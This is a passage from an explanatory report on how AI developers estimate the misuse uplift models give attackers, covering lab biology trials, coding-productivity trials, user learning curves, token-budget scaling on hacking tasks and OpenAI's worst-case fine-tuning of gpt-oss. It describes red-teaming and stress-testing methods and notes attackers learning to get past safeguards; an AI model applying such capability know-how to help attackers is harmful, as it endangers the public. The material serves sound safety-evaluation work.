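Part of the difference comes from the statistics. When success is common, an odds ratio looks larger than a risk ratio. In the cell-growing task, for example, people with models succeeded 1.25 times as often, but their odds of success were about 1.8 times as high. Comparing Zhang and colleagues' 4.16 with Hong and colleagues' 1.42 is therefore misleading. But the fairer figure of about 3.5 is still above the top of Hong and colleagues' interval, so models probably did help more on computer tasks.

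The main reason is probably that a model can do nearly all of a computer task. In many of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the models scored higher alone than with a novice. In a laboratory, the novice still has to follow the model's instructions correctly, notice when something has gone wrong, and then do the same for the next task. A model that helps with two core tasks but misleads people on the third may not help anyone finish.

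Models seemed to help beginners most with growing cells, which experts had expected to be hard for them because people usually learn it from a mentor. Beginners can follow good instructions for this task. Models helped least with assembling DNA, which involved analysing sequences, because they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, and a beginner may not be able to spot an error in a DNA sequence. The results therefore don't simply show that models help with knowledge and not with practical skills.

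*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests with those from laboratory trials. It recommends separate measurements for finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, physical work and recovering from failure. An evaluator could then see which part of an attack a model makes easier, instead of relying on a single overall number.

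### What would a longer trial change?

Hong and colleagues suggest that future trials may need to run longer so that participants have time to finish. As in the hospital case, the control group would also get more time, so uplift could rise or fall.

Suppose there are 100 people in each group. After eight weeks, 5 of those with models have finished and 40 are stuck on the last step. Without models, 7 have finished and 24 are stuck on the last step. Everyone then gets another eight weeks, and for simplicity only the people on the last step have a chance of finishing:

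| What happens in the extra eight weeks | Finished with models | Finished without | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original result) | 5 | 7 | −2 points |
| Half of each stuck group finishes | 25 | 19 | +6 points |
| 30% finish with models, 50% without | 17 | 19 | −2 points |
| 10% finish with models, 50% without | 9 | 19 | −10 points |

The second row seems the most natural guess, because the people with models had got further. But the last two rows are possible if a model's bad advice keeps people stuck. Something like this may have happened with DNA assembly, where the group with models was ahead until the final step.

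Zhang and colleagues asked participants for their best guess every 30 minutes, which provides some direct evidence of how uplift changes over time. On most of the problem sets, scores kept improving for people with models and stayed about the same for people without them, so a trial that stopped after half an hour would have found less uplift. On the longest task, however, the scores of people with models fell slightly. The gains were also measured over hours, on tasks where a model can supply the answer, and they may not continue for months in a laboratory.

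Over a long enough period, uplift can rise and then fall. Suppose people finish at a steady rate $r$ per week, so that the share who have finished by week $t$ is

$$1 - e^{-rt}.$$

Choose $r$ so that 6.6% of the internet-only group finish in eight weeks, and let people with models finish at 1.4 times that rate:

| Time | With models | Without | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks | 9.1% | 6.6% | 2.5 points | 1.38 |
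| Six months | 26.7% | 19.9% | 6.8 points | 1.34 |
| Two years | 71.1% | 58.8% | 12.3 points | 1.21 |
| Five years | 95.5% | 89.1% | 6.4 points | 1.07 |

After two years the difference is about five times as large as after eight weeks, but the ratio is smaller. A company that reports only the ratio could conclude that a longer trial found less uplift, even though the model helped many more people finish. Real people wouldn't finish at a steady rate, since they learn, give up and run out of money, but the example shows why researchers should report both success rates as well as the ratio.

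The difference also matters less to public safety if the success rates are high. If 59% of beginners could make a dangerous virus in two years without a model, the world would have a serious problem whether or not AI made it worse. The 6.6% who finished the core tasks in eight weeks didn't do anything close to that, because they made a harmless virus with materials that someone else supplied.

Parry and colleagues' forecasters thought the eight-week trial was a useful guide to longer projects. Most expected that if more novices succeeded at the core tasks, many more would succeed at a complete project over several months. This is only a forecast, and many of the forecasters had just overestimated how useful models would be.

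### Would real attackers do better or worse?

Some features of the Active Site trial probably make attackers look weaker than they are. Participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. A trained biologist would start with more skill, and Anthropic's chemistry testers found that Mythos 5 gave more help to people with more expertise. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, even modest help could matter more to states, which also have specialists and advanced equipment.

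Participants also couldn't study the tasks or use the models to work on them outside the sessions. They worked alone and couldn't ask anyone for help, even on a public forum. Real attackers can study in their own time, and some can divide the work among several people. The restrictions applied to both groups, so they probably lowered both success rates, but nobody knows how they affected the difference between the two rates.

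Models have also improved a great deal since the study, in which participants got GPT-5 only in the final weeks. Hong and colleagues mention newer systems built for biology that make fewer errors in analysing sequences. Such errors were one of the main problems with assembling DNA. They warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

Other features made the work easier than an attack would be. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and all the materials. They split the project into separate tasks, so nobody had to combine the pieces into a working whole, and they simplified some of the tasks. Active Site says the virus was simpler to make than influenza. Participants had no reason to hide what they were doing.

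Supplying the materials helps both groups succeed, but its effect on uplift is less obvious because it also removes a step at which a model might have helped. Anthropic's chemistry experts rated Mythos 5 highly on planning how to get materials, while teams in its biological trial found that getting them was one of the areas where the model helped least. A trial that left this step to the participants might therefore show more uplift in chemistry but not in biology.

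### Can developers run longer trials?

A full laboratory trial takes too long for most evaluation windows. In a post for METR (2026), a researcher who helped run the Active Site trial writes that four new frontier models came out during it. The project took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. The researcher thinks a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money, since a leading set of biology test questions cost even more, an estimated $2.9 million.

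Trials with experts would be harder still, because teams of experts are difficult to recruit and success is hard to define when they are trying to invent something new. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2025 RAND paper that identifies recruitment, realism and statistical power as major challenges for trials of this kind.

Longer trials would be more realistic but harder to recruit for. The Active Site trial offered about 24,000 hours of laboratory time, which would cover only 23 people working full time for six months. Participants would succeed more often if they had longer, which would partly make up for the smaller groups. With the steady rates in the earlier example, researchers would need about 1,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference after eight weeks, but only about 470 after six months. The total amount of work would be about the same, because each person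 would work for more than three times as long.

A METR researcher proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from any model's release, to check whether quicker tests are reliable. Developers would still run the quick tests on every model. The plan assumes companies can tighten safeguards after a release, so the researcher acknowledges that it wouldn't suit releases that can't be reversed or cases where even a few months of extra risk would be too dangerous.

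## Do people get more out of a model after months of use?

Even an eight-week trial would miss anything people learn about a model in their third or sixth month. Attackers who use a model for that long probably get more out of it. But most ordinary users seem to improve only slightly at using the model, and some people are much better at it than others from the start. Knowledge of the subject seems to matter more than practice with the model.

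Someone who "gets better with a model" could be improving at four different things:

| What improves | In the hospital case | Can evaluators supply it quickly? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The criminal learns to ask for a plan before asking for commands | Yes, by training participants or hiring practised users |
| Judging answers | The criminal notices when a suggestion won't work | Partly, by adding an expert to the team |
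| Tools around the model | The criminal builds a program that retries failed steps | Yes, by handing out a good scaffold |
| Knowledge of the subject | The criminal learns how hospital networks fit together | Only by recruiting people who already have it |

*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), which describes a randomised study of AI training, groups the first two together as "AI interaction competence". Only the fourth, learning about hospital networks, can happen without a model, so it also raises success rates in a control group.

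### How the Active Site participants used their models

Everyone in the Active Site trial, including the internet-only group, had four hours of training in using language models before the researchers assigned them to groups. The people with models then sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Their total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. About 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph is often the easiest way to ask what has gone wrong with a dish of cells. That figure doesn't count images uploaded to Claude, so the true share may be lower.

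Hong and colleagues found no clear relationship between heavier use and success at growing cells, the one core task that enough people completed for this comparison. The odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73), and the number of images people uploaded made no clear difference either. The researchers suggest that using a model well may take more prompting skill than people picked up in the training and the trial.

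That may be true, but these figures are weak evidence about learning. The interval is wide enough to include a large benefit from heavier use. The heavy and light users are also different people, and those who struggle have more reason to ask for help. Suppose one group finds the task easy, uses the model lightly and succeeds 80% of the time. Another group finds it hard and would succeed 40% of the time with light use, but uses the model heavily and reaches 60%. Heavy use raised the second group's success rate by 20 percentage points, yet that group still does worse than the light users.

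Heavy use doesn't necessarily make someone better at using a model, either, because a person can send thousands of prompts and make the same mistake in all of them. The trial wasn't designed to measure whether each person got more out of the model in week eight than in week two, which would be a better sign of improvement than how much they used it.

It did measure how opinions changed between weeks two and eight. People with models came to think the models were helping them less, while people without models became more confident that a model would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The people with models could have lost confidence because the models were disappointing, or because they had learned to spot bad answers, which is one of the four ways to improve.

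*Tailored to you* (2026), a study of chatbots that adapt to their users, found instead that participants rated the chatbot as more competent and useful with each session. Neither result shows whether anyone became more skilled, because people can be badly wrong about how much a model helps them.

### METR's trials with software developers

People can misjudge how much AI helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the developers believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster.

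The trial also gives some evidence about whether practice helps. Most of the developers used Cursor, an AI code editor, but only 44% had used it before. Those who had slowed down about as much as the others, and there was no clear sign of learning over the first 30 to 50 hours. With only 16 people, the researchers could easily have missed a modest improvement. They also accept that developers with much more experience might be faster with AI. A full-time attacker would pass 50 hours in little more than a week, so the trial gives almost no evidence about the effect of six months of use.

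METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first one. METR (2026) reports these changes in how long tasks took when AI was allowed:

| Developers | Change in time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

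The returning developers seem to have gone from slower to faster, which is consistent with a learning curve. But their tools improved over the same months, as more developers adopted agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The ten who returned may also differ from the six who didn't. The gap between returning and new developers could easily be due to chance, and the new developers worked on more varied projects.

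The sample was also skewed. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its figures suggest, but calls the data an unreliable signal. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates a speedup of about 20%, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a large effect. None of these results separate the effect of practice from the effect of better tools.

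The second trial did show that long use can change how people work *without* a model. One developer compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Another completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. If people become slower or less willing to work unaided, measured uplift rises even if they are no better at using the model. To estimate how much danger a model adds, evaluators should therefore compare an attacker who has one with someone who never relied on one.

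### Do long-standing users do better than new ones?

Records of ordinary use cover far more people than any trial can, and some cover months. But such data are usually subject to selection effects, as METR (2026) points out in a report on its own survey of AI use.

*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) used conversations from one week in February 2026 to compare people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a conversation that Claude judged successful. The gap fell to about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow kind of task, and was about 4 points after it also controlled for country, type of use and choice of model.

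Anthropic considers this consistent with learning by doing, but acknowledges that people who sign up early may be more technical and that those who get poor results may leave. Selection of this kind could produce the whole gap. Imagine 100 new users, of whom half succeed in 70% of their conversations and half in 50%, for an average of 60%. Nobody improves. After six months, 40 of the stronger users remain but only 20 of the weaker ones, and the average among those who are left is

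$$\frac{40 \times 70\% + 20 \times 50\%}{60} \approx 63\%.$$

The comparison could also understate how much people learn, because the "new" group includes people with up to six months of practice. If most learning happens in the first few weeks, many of them have already done most of theirs.

Following the same people over time avoids much of this problem. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) tracked about 12,000 people who appeared to be new to Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. It compared the first quarter of each person's active days with the last. Messages became 6 to 10% more complex, but the share of completed tasks rose by only 0 to 2%. Light and heavy users differed from each other about ten times as much as individual users changed over time, and the people who became heavy users already differed from the others early on. Copilot's users as a group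 did change, mainly because new people arrived with different habits.

People also seem to settle into those habits quickly. Copilot users tried 10 to 30% fewer kinds of task in the last quarter of their active days than in the first. According to Hicke and Tomlinson's summary, *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a study of public chat logs, concludes that users' ways of phrasing requests form within their first three to five conversations.

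This is the best evidence against a long learning curve, but it has two serious weaknesses. First, a language model judged whether each task was complete, and when two people labelled a sample of conversations, they agreed only 62% of the time. Hicke and Tomlinson treat this measure of success mainly as a sign of how concrete the user's task was. Second, more than 60% of the population's Copilot tasks at the start of the period were simple factual lookups, which leave little room for improvement, whereas running an agent against a practice network for six months leaves much more.

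Even a small improvement could matter to an attacker who has to get several things right. In the earlier example of an attack with six steps, a 70% chance at each step gave a 12% chance of completing them all. If practice added 4 points to each step, the overall chance would be

$$0.74^6 \approx 16\%,$$

which is about 40% higher than before. A successful conversation is much easier than a step in an attack, though, so nobody should assume that Anthropic's figure carries over.

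### Knowledge of the subject

Users' knowledge is associated with much larger differences in success. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude rated how expert each user seemed at the task and looked for hard evidence of success, such as passing tests. It found such evidence in 15% of novices' sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for people at the intermediate level or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else.

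Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate. That is worrying for the hospital case, because a criminal could plausibly reach intermediate knowledge of networks in six months but is unlikely to become a leading expert. A programming background mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs.

However, the ratings reflect prompting and judgement as well as knowledge of the subject, because Claude based them partly on how precisely people gave instructions and whether they corrected its mistakes. Someone whose session goes well may also look more expert as a result. Anthropic compared different people rather than following novices as they became experts.

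Knowing more about a task can also reduce the uplift a person gets from a model. Becker and colleagues found moderate evidence that AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they knew best. This is compatible with Anthropic's results, because an expert may succeed with a model more often than a novice does and still need it less.

### Do better models need less skill?

Practice would matter less if newer models worked well even for inexperienced users. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in METR's first trial recalls that later models, such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, needed vastly less guidance than earlier ones. This is one person's impression, and the trial showed how unreliable such impressions are, but usage data also suggest this.

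Anthropic (2026) reports in its June Economic Index that someone producing a blog post or article in an ordinary chat typically went through 13 rounds of back-and-forth with Claude, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. Claude Code sessions use stronger models more often, but users still delegated more in Claude Code when Anthropic compared sessions on the same model. Anthropic thinks the product probably matters more than the model. If so, software now does some of the work of guiding the model that users once had to learn to do themselves.

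Companies also build the habits of experienced users into their products. The Decoder describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users did so more often. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from 14 August 2026 new sessions on several plans started in a mode that leaves more of these approvals to the software. Beginners on those plans now start with a way of working that earlier users tended to adopt with experience.

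For prompting and tools, this makes short studies more representative of long use. In an invented example, people using an old model succeed 20% of the time in their first week and 50% after six months, so a one-week study misses 30 percentage points. With a new model, they start at 60% and reach 70%, so the study misses only 10 points, even though the new model is more dangerous.

A new model could also widen the gap between new and experienced users. If months of use took people from 40% to 90% with that model, a one-week study would miss 50 points. A stronger agent lets a skilled user do more, and Anthropic found that each prompt from an expert set off more than twice as many actions as a prompt from a novice. Over the seven months to April 2026, the advantage of people in software jobs stayed the same, even though they and people in other jobs both succeeded more often. Anthropic suggests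 that if the benefit of expertise begins to fall, models are starting to supply the judgement that users now bring. Models have improved a great deal since April, so this may already have begun.

Simpler tools are least likely to replace skill in laboratory work, where a beginner still has to notice the model's mistakes.

### Would attackers learn faster than ordinary users?

Some attackers would probably get more out of a model after months of use. An attacker with one goal may work toward it every day, while most Copilot users had no particular reason to get better at using the tool. Quick feedback should also help hackers learn which of a model's suggestions to distrust, but someone growing a virus may wait days for each result.

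Attackers also have to learn how to get past a model's safeguards, and studies of lawful use hardly cover that learning. But it only brings attackers to the point where evaluators with a helpful-only model start.

In Anthropic's usage data, selection makes learning look larger than it is. Evaluators don't need to separate the two when they consider attackers, because those still trying after six months are equally dangerous whether they improved with practice or were already skilled and the weaker ones gave up.

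Evaluators could therefore match many long-term attackers without running a long study. If users differ from each other much more than each improves with practice, evaluators would gain more by recruiting people who already use models well than by giving average participants another month. They could also give participants a good scaffold on the first day. Active Site's trial instead tested ordinary novices with ordinary chat products, and Hong and colleagues accept that it may underestimate what more proficient novices could do.

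### How to measure the learning curve

To find out how much practice helps, researchers would have to assign it at random. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* sets out a small version of this. Participants take a test, some of them spend a few days on a training programme, and then everyone takes a second test with overlapping but not identical questions. A study of misuse could extend the practice to six months and use practice networks like the one in the hospital case:

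| Group | What they practise for six months |
|---|---|
| A | Nothing |
| B | Breaking into practice networks, without a model |
| C | Unrelated work, with a model |
| D | Breaking into practice networks, with a model |

Everyone would then face the same set of new networks. As in METR's trials, the researchers would randomly choose the networks on which each person could use the model. Group C's advantage over group A when both have the model would show how much general skill with models helps. Group B's advantage over group A would show how much knowing about networks helps. To estimate uplift after six months, the researchers should compare group D with the model to group B without it, because people in group D may have forgotten how to work unaided.

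Researchers could test the other kinds of improvement separately. If they gave group A the tools that group D had built, and group A then did nearly as well, most of the benefit of practice would come from the tools. Planting errors in some of the model's answers would show whether practised users catch more of them. Some participants should also switch to a newer model for the test, since skill with one model may not carry over to the next.

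METR's experience suggests that keeping people in the study would be difficult, especially those who have to work without a model. The researchers would need to pay well and report everyone who dropped out. They should also stagger the start dates, so that people with one, three and six months of practice take the test in the same week with the same model. Otherwise, improvements in the models could be mistaken for improvements in the users' skill.

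If most of the improvement came in the first month, developers could fit that month of practice into their existing schedules. They could have participants practise on the previous model before the new one was ready, then keep the evaluation itself short.

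## How can a result from a small test be extended to a better-resourced attacker?

Some attackers will have more money, knowledge or time than the evaluators, even if the evaluators recruit practised users and give them a good scaffold. A company then has to estimate how much further such an attacker would get. There are four ways to do this, each with its own assumption:

| Method | In the hospital case | Assumption |
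|---|---|---|
| Match the attacker's effort | Give the testers the criminal's budget, tools and time | The company has described the attacker correctly |
| Test at several budgets and extrapolate | Measure success at $250, $500 and $1,000, then extend the trend | The trend continues beyond the largest budget tested |
| Add a safety margin | Treat the model as dangerous at 40% success instead of 50% | Attackers' further gains will be smaller than the margin |
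| Give the testers extra help | Tell the model which server has the flaw | The help is worth at least as much as what the attacker knows |

A company can combine these methods, for instance by extrapolating to the attacker's budget and then leaving a margin in case the forecast is too low.

### Can evaluators simply spend as much?

If evaluators test with the same resources an attacker would have, they don't need a forecast, and several safety policies and the EU's code already call for this. Matching an attacker's computing resources is often cheap. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, models could use up to 50 million tokens on each attempt at a hacking task. An attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $5,000. Irregular, which ran its own tests for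 the same study, spent close to $100 per attempt on some harder tasks.

A company can therefore match most criminals' computing budgets on tasks like these. It can't match a state that spends $10 million on one target, or fit six months of work into four weeks. It also has to know what resources attackers have, which is difficult when some use stolen computing power.

### Larger budgets for hacking tasks

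Until late 2025, giving a model more tokens rarely changed its results on hacking tasks, because models lost track of the task or couldn't recover from mistakes. AISI and Irregular found that newer models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

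The effect on time horizons was larger. In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported time horizons at an 80% success rate, rather than the 50% METR used for GPT-5.6 Sol. For the best models, the horizon on narrow hacking tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. An evaluator who used only the smaller budget would have underestimated the horizon about sevenfold.

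The error also grows as models improve, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. AISI found that the trend in time horizons for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts them off first. AISI estimates that a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. One of its simulated network attacks, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. If the practice hospital network is equally demanding and the evaluators stop at 5 million, they learn almost nothing from a failure about whether the model could break in. AISI is trying to find the smallest budget at which a failure would be informative.

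Spending more on each attempt isn't always the best use of an attacker's money. Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If 100 attempts at $10 each produce five successes, each success costs $200. In the AISI and Irregular tests, the cost per success first fell as the budget per attempt rose, because more attempts had time to succeed. It then rose, because the extra tokens went to attempts that had already gone wrong. Past that point, an attacker would do better to start a new attempt than to extend an old one.

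### Where the curves flatten

Hacking tasks are unusual in how much models gain from a larger budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models much larger budgets than usual on five tests outside hacking. The last column here divides the average gain by the number of doublings:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Gain in points | Points per doubling |
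|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | Less than 0.1 |

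The total gain on TerminalBench was small, but its budget rose by less than 50%, and all six models were still improving at the limit. HealthBench showed no meaningful improvement from more than 600 times as many tokens. The FrontierMath figure is less certain because the test had only 12 problems.

McFadyen and colleagues also included earlier data on hacking. All ten models tested on AISI's 71 narrow tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stopped improving, apparently because it couldn't do the harder steps, and Mythos Preview had stopped after completing most of them. Evaluators who find a plateau therefore also need to look at the score. A plateau near zero offers some reassurance about a better-resourced attacker, but one near the top may only mean that the test is too easy.

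AISI thinks extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work. For example, a model can run an exploit it has written to see whether it works, but it can't test its medical advice on a patient. This suggests that evaluators shouldn't use the rate of improvement on a hacking test to predict improvement in biological planning. They also can't assume that a flat curve on a written biology test would stay flat for an attacker with a laboratory, who could try the plan and tell the model what went wrong.

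Repeated attempts have a similar limit. METR's (2026) review of ways to measure ability against spending cites research in which the share of problems a model solved at least once kept rising as attempts increased ten-thousandfold. But without an automatic check, common methods of picking out the right answer stopped improving after several hundred attempts. An attacker who generates 10,000 plans would therefore still need a way to identify the one that works.

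### METR's results against spending

For some problems, a richer attacker may gain little by buying more AI. METR (2026) studied this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR interviewed two prolific contributors and estimated that a person needs about 16 hours to cut the training time by another 1%, at a cost of roughly $2,500, including wages.

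METR then had AI agents work on the problem without human help, in six expensive runs. For each run, it estimated an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and a human would make equal progress. After more than $10,000 of spending, the estimates ranged from $0 to $3,000. So the best agents gave better value than people on small budgets, but people did better on large ones. An attacker with $50,000 for a problem like this should probably spend much of it on skilled people, if they can find any willing to help. People and agents working together might do better than either alone, but METR didn't test this.

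GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also appeared to make progress, but when METR retested their final programs, the programs were no faster than the one the models had started from. METR had plotted the best result so far, which can never get worse, so a few lucky measurements looked like a rising curve. An evaluator who extended that curve to a larger budget would have forecast gains that didn't exist. Newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made real improvements.

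The philosopher Toby Ord worries that record time horizons could become "the Formula 1 of AI performance", showing what is possible but not what is practical. Practicality matters less to a state, which may be willing to spend heavily, than to a criminal who wants a profit. Evaluators should therefore report results at small budgets as well as large ones.

### A worked extrapolation

Suppose a company runs its model on 100 hacking tasks and spends up to $1,000 on each. The success rate is 10% at $250, 15% at $500 and 20% at $1,000, so each doubling adds 5 points. The company wants to know how an attacker would do with $50,000 per task. That is

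$$\log_2 \frac{50{,}000}{1{,}000} \approx 5.6$$

doublings above the largest budget it tested, so the forecast is

$$20 + 5.6 \times 5 \approx 48\%.$$

Testing at $50,000 directly would cost up to $5 million, compared with $100,000 for the smaller test. But the forecast depends heavily on what happens above $1,000:

| What happens above $1,000 | Success rate at $50,000 |
|---|---|
| Each doubling adds 5 points up to $4,000, then nothing | 30% |
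| Each doubling adds 3 points | 37% |
| Each doubling adds 5 points | 48% |
| Each doubling adds 8 points | 65% |

If the company considers the model dangerous at 50%, only the last of these forecasts puts it over the threshold. The average gains that McFadyen and colleagues found outside hacking were all below 5 points per doubling, so 3 points would be a better guess for tests like FrontierMath. For hacking, AISI gives a hypothetical example in which success rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling.

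Even if the trend is perfectly straight, sampling error from one run on each of 100 tasks gives the forecast a 95% interval of roughly 26% to 71%. Running four times as many tasks would narrow the interval to about 37% to 59% and cost $400,000. For the same money, the company could instead run the original 100 tasks up to $4,000 each and see whether the success rate reaches 30%, as the trend implies. The longer runs are probably the better use of the money, because they test whether the trend continues.

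Long extrapolations have sometimes worked. METR quotes figures for AlphaCode, an older system for solving programming problems, whose success rate rose from near zero with one attempt to over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million. Each thousandfold increase added about 15 percentage points, so extrapolating from the first thousand attempts at that rate would have given a good forecast for a million.

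The choice of curve can matter as much as the data. METR describes two common shapes: a fixed gain for each doubling of resources, as in this example, and a power law, in which each doubling multiplies the result by the same factor. A power law through 10% at $250 and 20% at $1,000 would forecast an impossible success rate of 141% at $50,000. The fixed-gain curve would also pass 100%, but only above about $65 million per task.

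The company also has to use the same tasks at every budget. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* says AI costs are rising both because models are completing larger tasks and because they are using more computing on a task of a given size. If the company spent $250 on short tasks and $1,000 on long ones, it would mix up the two and couldn't tell what an attacker gains by spending more on the same target.

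### Why expertise and time are harder

Money is the easiest resource to extrapolate because it comes in equal units. Evaluators can pause a run at $250, record the result, and let it continue to $1,000. They can also repeat the test later with another copy of the same model.

Expertise has no standard unit, so an evaluator can't test one person with half a virologist's knowledge and then another with twice as much. Years of training are a poor measure, because someone could study for a decade without learning the one thing that would make an attack work. A single fact might take an attacker from certain failure to likely success, and trends among less knowledgeable participants wouldn't predict that jump.

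Calendar time can be measured, but evaluators can't get more of it before a release. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning program. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight. This gives researchers a useful curve of progress against time, but only up to eight hours. An attacker who works full time for six months puts in about 1,040 hours, which is about seven doublings of eight hours.

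The curve may also change during those months as attackers learn, recruit people and switch to better models. People who have a week often work differently from the start than people who have a day. For example, the first eight hours of a six-month project might look much worse than an eight-hour trial because they are spent mostly on reading and ordering equipment. METR therefore recommends telling both humans and AI agents their budget in advance.

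Even money is hard to extrapolate if it buys different things at different budgets. In METR's NanoGPT runs, experiments accounted for about 70–90% of the cost of most runs, so a forecast based only on tokens would have left out most of the spending. A criminal might spend the first $1,000 on computing and the next $49,000 on an experienced hacker. The company's curve, measured by buying tokens, doesn't show what the hacker would add.

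### Giving testers help that an attacker might have

Evaluators can partly make up for missing expertise by giving the model or the participants some of what an expert attacker would know. In the hospital case, they could tell the model which server has the flaw. If it still can't break in, the company has much stronger evidence, because even an attacker who knew where to look would have to get past the step that stopped the model.

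If the hint does lead to success, the company has to ask who could do without it. Suppose the model never breaks in alone but succeeds 40% of the time with the hint, and 30% of attackers could find the right server themselves. The average success rate across attackers is then

$$0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0 = 12\%.$$

The rate for the best-informed attackers is still 40%, so if the company is worried about them, it would compare that figure with the threshold.

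McFadyen and colleagues measured how much models improved when they could answer each question repeatedly. After each attempt, the researchers told the models either whether the answer was right or only that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts raised the success rate by 25.2 points when models knew whether they were right and by 9.3 points when they didn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. The researchers found no significant difference on the other three tests.

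This feedback is realistic for many hacking tasks, since an attacker usually finds out whether an exploit worked. For a scientific question that nobody around the attacker can answer, it provides more help than the attacker would have. Evaluators who provide it for such questions are in effect assuming that the attacker can consult an expert, and they should state this when they report the result.

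Testers can also help too much. If a tester completes the hardest step, the model's success is little evidence of what an ordinary attacker could do. But if testers withhold help, the result may understate what a skilled attacker could do. OpenAI's experts weren't allowed to give Astra ideas when it attacked the web browser, so that test showed what the model could do by itself, not what experts could do with it. A company could run both versions and publish both results with a description of the help. Even then, it can supply only the knowledge it has, and a state's hackers may know of flaws that no evaluator has heard of.

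### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to act as a capable attacker would, training the model further to maximise its abilities in biology and hacking. Their paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), assumes an attacker who has strong technical skills, good infrastructure for training models, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but who could not build a model of this quality from scratch. It doesn't specify how much time or how many people the attacker had.

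Testing a retrained version of gpt-oss is a much more demanding test than running the released version, which refuses many dangerous requests. Overall, the retrained model was still less capable than OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below its "High" threshold in both biology and cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not substantially advance them. This result contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

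The study is good evidence that a well-funded attacker could not quickly make gpt-oss far more dangerous. OpenAI probably had better training tools than most attackers with the same budget. But the conclusion also depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly. If the earlier tests underestimated o3, a model slightly weaker than o3 could also have been over the threshold.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the limits of gpt-oss. Their training data were fairly small and left out some relevant skills, such as exploiting previously unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolds were simple, and other researchers had shown that more elaborate ones could help. An attacker who downloads the model today can use better scaffolds than anyone had in 2025.

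Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the model's results on a set of professional-level hacking challenges and extrapolated from it to estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of them. They thought this might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker who was privately searching public code for flaws. Someone attacking a live network would probably attract attention long before the 367th attempt, so the forecast is less worrying for that kind of attack.

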